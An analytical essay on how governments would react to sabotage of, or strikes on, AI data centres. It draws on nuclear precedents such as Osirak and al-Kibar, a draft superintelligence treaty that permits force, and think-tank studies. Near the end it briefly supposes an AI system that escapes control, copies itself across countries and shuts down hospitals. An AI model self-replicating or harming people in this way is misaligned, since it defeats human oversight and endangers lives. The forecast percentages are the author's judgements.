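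In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed in *TIME* that governments agree to shut down the largest AI data centres, with no exceptions for armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes his statement that if a country outside the agreement built one anyway, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He later explained that he did not mean a nuclear first strike. Critics replied online that bombing a country for ignoring a treaty it never signed is not treaty enforcement. One added that Israel's raid on Osirak was no precedent because it had been unlawful.

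MIRI's researchers have since drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training above 10²². Countries would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its governing council.

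Article XII of the draft lets a member use force, as a last resort, against any state, including one that never joined, if it has credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. The member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb them. It would have to say publicly what it had attacked and what would make it stop, and it could not use the operation to take territory or change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate, impose sanctions or call the attack aggression. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran.

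Proponents of the treaty expect nearly all other states to follow the United States and China into it, some reluctantly. They also admit that neither country is worried enough yet to agree to a halt.

*The Manhattan Trap* doubts that members would have to enforce such a treaty. If superintelligence endangers whoever builds it, no state would want to build it, given even limited trust that others were not building it either. Scher and colleagues still want the threat of force, to deter governments that wrongly think superintelligence would be good for them. Their worry seems more realistic, because a government that refuses to join probably also rejects the treaty's premise about the danger.

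In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that, even without a treaty, a great power would try to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, since the rival might either dominate it or lose control of the AI. It would perhaps begin by covertly spoiling the training, and in the extreme case would physically damage data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how a confrontation would escalate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side would need to be able to see what the other was doing and sabotage it. The theory is mainly about rivals, and leaves open how other governments would react if one rival attacked another.

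Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have been the most persistent critics of such strikes, starting with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. He would rather the two countries formally promised not to attack each other's AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

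*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough that an attacker would gain little by striking it.

Another RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, considered three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. It put the probability of war low, but found that a state was more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. Third states would find an attack to keep a monopoly much harder to excuse, because a government that already had AGI could hardly claim that it was in danger of falling behind.

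The idea of striking AI computing reached a mainstream Washington think tank in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Stokes discusses options including military strikes on Chinese data centres, even before China has AGI. According to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), he thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

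William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called the idea of such strikes extremely reckless and warned that they could start a war between two nuclear powers, according to the Chinese-language news site Huaqiaowang. The site's commentator accused American think-tankers and politicians of violating the basic norms of international relations by making such threats. This commentary was not an official statement, but Chinese diplomats would probably say something similar after a real strike.

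### Where the nuclear analogy fails

When Israel bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, other governments could compare the target's conduct with its promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI has no such treaty, no international inspectors and no board that can declare a country in breach.

An American ally that wanted to avoid judging a strike on China could not talk about Chinese violations instead, as Denmark did with Iran's in June 2025. But China would also lack Iraq's best argument from 1981, a clean record with inspectors.

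Governments would also struggle to agree on what counted as dangerous. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but the computing needed to train an AI model of a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. An attacker who claimed that a rival had crossed a threshold would first have to persuade other governments of what the threshold was that year.

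Many governments might not believe in the danger, whereas nobody at the Security Council in 1981 doubted that an Iraqi atomic bomb would work. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power.

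In 1981, Israel said it had to destroy the Osirak reactor before it started up, because bombing it later could spread fallout. A government attacking an AI data centre would have a closely similar reason to strike before training ended, because developers can copy a finished model to other computers, and destroying the original data centre would then no longer remove it. But at that stage the model would not yet have harmed anyone. The attack would be preventive on almost any definition, and the attacker would probably have even less evidence to show other governments than Israel had.

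The biggest difference from a strike on a nuclear site is that AI chips also do ordinary commercial work. The Osirak reactor had never run and had no customers when Israel bombed it. A data centre can train a new model one month and run services for banks the next. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to verify how they were being used. When Iran hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf, other countries mostly heard about the disruption to banks and a taxi app.

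Governments might be more tolerant of a strike on AI computing than of one on a nuclear programme. A burning data centre does not spread radiation, which was the IAEA's main worry about strikes near the Bushehr power station. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and no comparable treaty recognises a right to AI.

### Four kinds of attack

The table applies the six causes from the nuclear cases: ties to the attacker, the target's record with inspectors, whether anyone claims the attack or complains, harm to third states, the target's other conduct, and the veto. The confidence levels are judgements, not calculated frequencies.

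| Attack | Attacker's friends | Target's friends | Other states | Security Council | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage of one project | Silence | Silence unless the target complains | Silence | No resolution | Fairly high |
| Open strike between the United States and China | Mostly restraint if the US attacks; little open support if China does | Condemnation | Calls for restraint, many condemnations | Deadlock | Very high for the Council, moderate for the rest |
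| Disabling AI computing worldwide | Mostly condemnation | Nearly every state is a target | Condemnation | Veto if a permanent member did it; otherwise condemnation and perhaps sanctions | High for condemnation, low for penalties |
| Enforcing a widely ratified treaty | Support | Condemnation | Acceptance if the Council authorised force; a split if not | Could authorise force if no permanent member objects | Moderate with authorisation, low without |

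### Covert sabotage

If American hackers quietly corrupted the training of one Chinese model, its developers might take weeks to notice and much longer to work out who was responsible. China might then prefer to hide its security failure, as Syria hid its reactor, and the United States would say nothing. Other governments would have nothing to vote on and no damage of their own to complain about.

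Sabotaging a training run would resemble the strike on al-Kibar, except that there would be even less to see. There is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that other governments would stay silent. Stuxnet is a similar precedent. The Security Council never passed a resolution about it, even though officials and journalists widely attributed it to the United States and Israel. Some lawyers would also hesitate to call the sabotage a use of force, so governments could treat it as espionage, which most of them practise themselves.

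The silence would be much less likely to last if the malware spread to other customers' computers, or if China published evidence and asked for support. China's partners would then probably condemn the United States, and most others would ask for proof. The Council would still do nothing, since the United States could veto any text that blamed it.

### An open strike between great powers

If the United States openly bombed data centres in China, its allies could not claim not to know about it. Most of them avoided saying whether the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 were legal, and they would want to avoid the question again. But Iran could do little to Japan or Germany, whereas China could fire at American bases in Japan and cut off trade with almost anyone. Most allies would probably call for restraint and stress that they had not taken part. Australia openly supported both American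 attacks on Iran, but it would have good reason to hesitate over an attack that might lead to nuclear war. A few allies, such as Spain, might condemn the strike, and Russia, Iran and much of the Non-Aligned Movement almost certainly would.

The reaction would be different if China attacked data centres in the United States. America's allies would condemn China immediately, and NATO's members would have to decide whether the attack triggered their promise to defend one another. Russia would probably blame American pressure on China without quite endorsing the bombing. Many developing countries would ask both sides to stop, regardless of who started it, because they trade with both. The forecasts for particular groups of states deserve moderate confidence at best, perhaps 65 per cent, because no nuclear-armed great power has ever openly bombed another's homeland.

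Deadlock in the Security Council is much more certain, because the attacker could veto a condemnation and the target could veto anything that excused the attack. Other members could still call an emergency session of the General Assembly, but its most urgent task would be to seek a ceasefire. Governments would soon be discussing the war rather than the bombed site, as they did during the war between Iran and Iraq.

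The location of the data centre could matter as much as its owner. American companies run AI computing in other countries, including the Gulf monarchies. A country that wants to hurt an American AI company without bombing America may see a site in the Gulf as a safer target. Brookings points out that data centres are costly to conceal, and that an attacker can take a large one offline by damaging its cooling systems, transformers or generators. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Iran's attacks punished both American companies and the local organisations that relied on them.

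If China bombed an American-owned site in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates would be the legal victim and could ask for a resolution like the one that about 135 governments co-sponsored against Iran in March 2026. Many governments that would not take sides between Washington and Beijing could vote for it. China would veto the resolution, but the vote would embarrass China more than a vote about a strike on a site in Virginia.

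### Disabling AI computing everywhere

Conventional bombing could not do this. The attacker would need malware of extraordinary reach or, as in Yudkowsky's example, a very powerful AI. The case is still worth considering because it reverses the conditions that kept governments quiet about al-Kibar.

Spending gives a rough idea of who would lose the most. In written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. He said that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, which is about 37 times Alibaba's yearly average. The comparison exaggerates the American lead because it compares four companies with one, and because American companies also build abroad. Even so, an attacker who destroyed AI chips everywhere would probably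 destroy more American property than anyone else's.

The losses from a strike on AI computing would reach far beyond the United States and China. In 2026, attackers hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Iran, Ukraine and Russia. Countries with few chips would suffer too, because their companies rent computing from abroad. For example, a hospital in Ghana may use an AI service that runs on chips in Ireland or Virginia, and it would lose that service if those chips stopped working.

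Each country's losses would depend on what the attacker counted as AI computing. GPUs also run video games, scientific simulations and the graphics on home computers, so destroying all of them would harm households directly. An attacker could instead adopt the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty and spare clusters of up to 16 H100 chips. Homes and small firms would then keep their own machines, but many universities and companies would lose theirs, and small firms would lose the cloud services they rent.

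An attacker's ties to other governments would protect it from criticism less than usual. Japan and most Gulf monarchies restrained their criticism of the American strikes on Iran partly because their own countries were not the target. If the United States disabled their data centres, they would have a direct grievance. Some would still soften their language because they need American protection, but they would find it hard to justify silence to companies and voters who had lost services overnight.

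After the strike on al-Kibar, only Syria had to choose to keep quiet, and it had a secret to protect. Suppose that 30 governments had each lost important data centres, and that each independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all of them would is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Real governments watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent, and a shared fear could keep many of them quiet. But one government is enough to start a complaint. If nobody knew who was responsible, governments could not condemn anyone by name, but they would certainly demand an investigation.

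The attacker could also point to little in the victims' conduct to justify the strike. It could cite no finding of non-compliance against them, and most would only have owned computers. It might argue that they were all helping to build something that would kill everyone. If that is true, the attack may have saved their lives, but they would have to take the attacker's word for it because there would be no evidence of a disaster that never happened.

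Governments would look closely at whether the attacker had also destroyed its own chips. If it had kept them, it would have a monopoly, and few would believe it had acted for humanity's sake. Disabling its own AI industry along with everyone else's would be a major sacrifice and much better evidence of sincerity than a speech. A few governments that already feared AI might then excuse the attack. Others, far behind in AI, might be privately pleased that the leaders had lost their advantage. They would probably still vote to condemn the attack, since doing so would carry little risk and many would also want compensation.

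Poorer countries would also complain that such strikes would keep them scientifically backward. Uganda made this argument about strikes on nuclear programmes in 1981, and it would be more persuasive if one country had decided which computers all the others could own.

If a permanent member of the Security Council was responsible, it would veto any condemnation there, perhaps against the votes of all fourteen other members. The General Assembly would then almost certainly meet in emergency session. In 1981 it voted 109 to 2 for penalties against Israel over an attack on a single Iraqi reactor, and there is little reason to expect it to be more lenient about an attack on most of its own members. If another state was responsible, the permanent members would all be victims and could agree on sanctions within days. If a private laboratory was responsible, other governments would probably blame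 the state where it was based, at least for failing to stop it.

Broad condemnation is therefore very likely, perhaps 90 per cent, if governments know who carried out the strike and feel free to speak. They might not feel free, because an attacker that could disable the world's data centres might be able to disable much else, and governments vulnerable to such an attack could prefer to negotiate in private. In Yudkowsky's example, which is an extreme case, the attacker might be so powerful that other governments' reactions no longer mattered.

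It is much harder to predict whether governments would penalise the attacker than whether they would condemn it. Victims would have stronger reasons to impose penalties than governments had after the Osirak strike, but they would also want to rebuild, and a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. If the attacker controlled the supply, it could offer replacements to countries that limited their response. Some victims might respond with force instead of diplomacy. Armed forces also rent commercial computing, so a nuclear-armed government that suddenly lost its data centres might think a larger attack had begun.

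### Enforcing a treaty

A widely ratified treaty on AI would establish limits, inspections and a procedure for declaring a country in breach, all of which are lacking today. Governments that wanted to excuse an attack could then point to the target's violations, as some did with Iran. An attack on a member that had hidden a large cluster would be easier to defend diplomatically than any of the nuclear strikes, because the other members would have promised beforehand not to punish such an attack.

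The promise would not make the attack lawful. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter puts members' duties under the Charter above their duties under other agreements. Most lawyers also think that states cannot opt out of the ban on force by treaty. Scher and colleagues respond in Article XII that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). To agree, governments would have to accept a very broad definition of self-defence, which hardly any have openly done so far.

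Security Council authorisation would solve the legal problem, and it would be easier to get than usual because the United States and China, the leaders of the proposed treaty, are both permanent members. The draft suggests that a member appeal to the Council before using force, except in an emergency, but does not require the Council's consent. Requiring consent would probably do more to win over countries outside the treaty than anything now in Article XII. However, it would also let Russia, France or Britain block an attack that the United States and China thought urgent.

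If the UN Security Council approved a strike on AI computing, most governments would probably accept it (about 75 per cent likely). The closest precedent is the bombing of Iraq's reactors in 1991, to which almost nobody objected. The target's friends would still object, however, and the 1991 coalition had the advantage that Iraq had just invaded Kuwait.

The reaction to an attack without approval would depend heavily on the target. Many governments might tolerate an attack on a small, isolated state, but an attack on India would divide the treaty's members, regardless of what they had signed. The United States and China, the states most able to carry out an attack, would also at first be the only ones reviewing whether it had been justified, so some outsiders would suspect them of protecting their lead. The best answer to that suspicion is that the draft would stop their own large training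 runs too, and inspectors would have to be able to prove that those runs had stopped.

A country that had withdrawn would be an especially awkward target. The draft requires it to give a year's notice and remove or destroy its large chip clusters before leaving, but members could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Many governments, particularly those that had joined reluctantly, would sympathise with a country that had followed the withdrawal rules and was then threatened.

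### What could change governments' minds

Many people already fear AI. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such opinions make a treaty easier to imagine, but they are weaker evidence of support for strikes, because people who want slower AI may not want anyone to use bombs to slow it. The views of researchers and petitioners are also a poor guide to how India or Brazil would vote.

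CNAS notes that the presidents of the two leading AI powers discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told officials to set up a channel for further talks. If the talks produced limits that each side could check, governments could use them to judge an attack. Until then, the talks make an attack harder to excuse. Critics of the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly pointed out that the attackers had interrupted negotiations.

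A visible disaster could change opinions much faster. Mazarr expects a series of incidents, some very dangerous, in which people misuse AI or lose control of it. If an AI system running in one country shut down hospitals in ten others, and that country's government refused to switch it off, the victims could point to actual deaths, an identifiable data centre and a refused request. Some governments would call the shutdown an armed attack, and many more would excuse a strike that stopped it. Governments can move quickly when the harm is plain, as when the Security Council reaffirmed the right of self-defence one day after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

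Most AI disasters would probably offer a weaker case for a strike. A government whose own AI had caused one would usually want to switch it off too, so there would be no running system to strike. If the system had copied itself to other countries, destroying one building would not stop it, and governments would need each other's cooperation to shut down the rest. They might also react by improving their defences. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the United States should make resilience and risk management central to its AI strategy. The disaster could also easily begin in the United States, where companies are spending the most on AI, and hardly any governments would support a strike there, even if they were furious.
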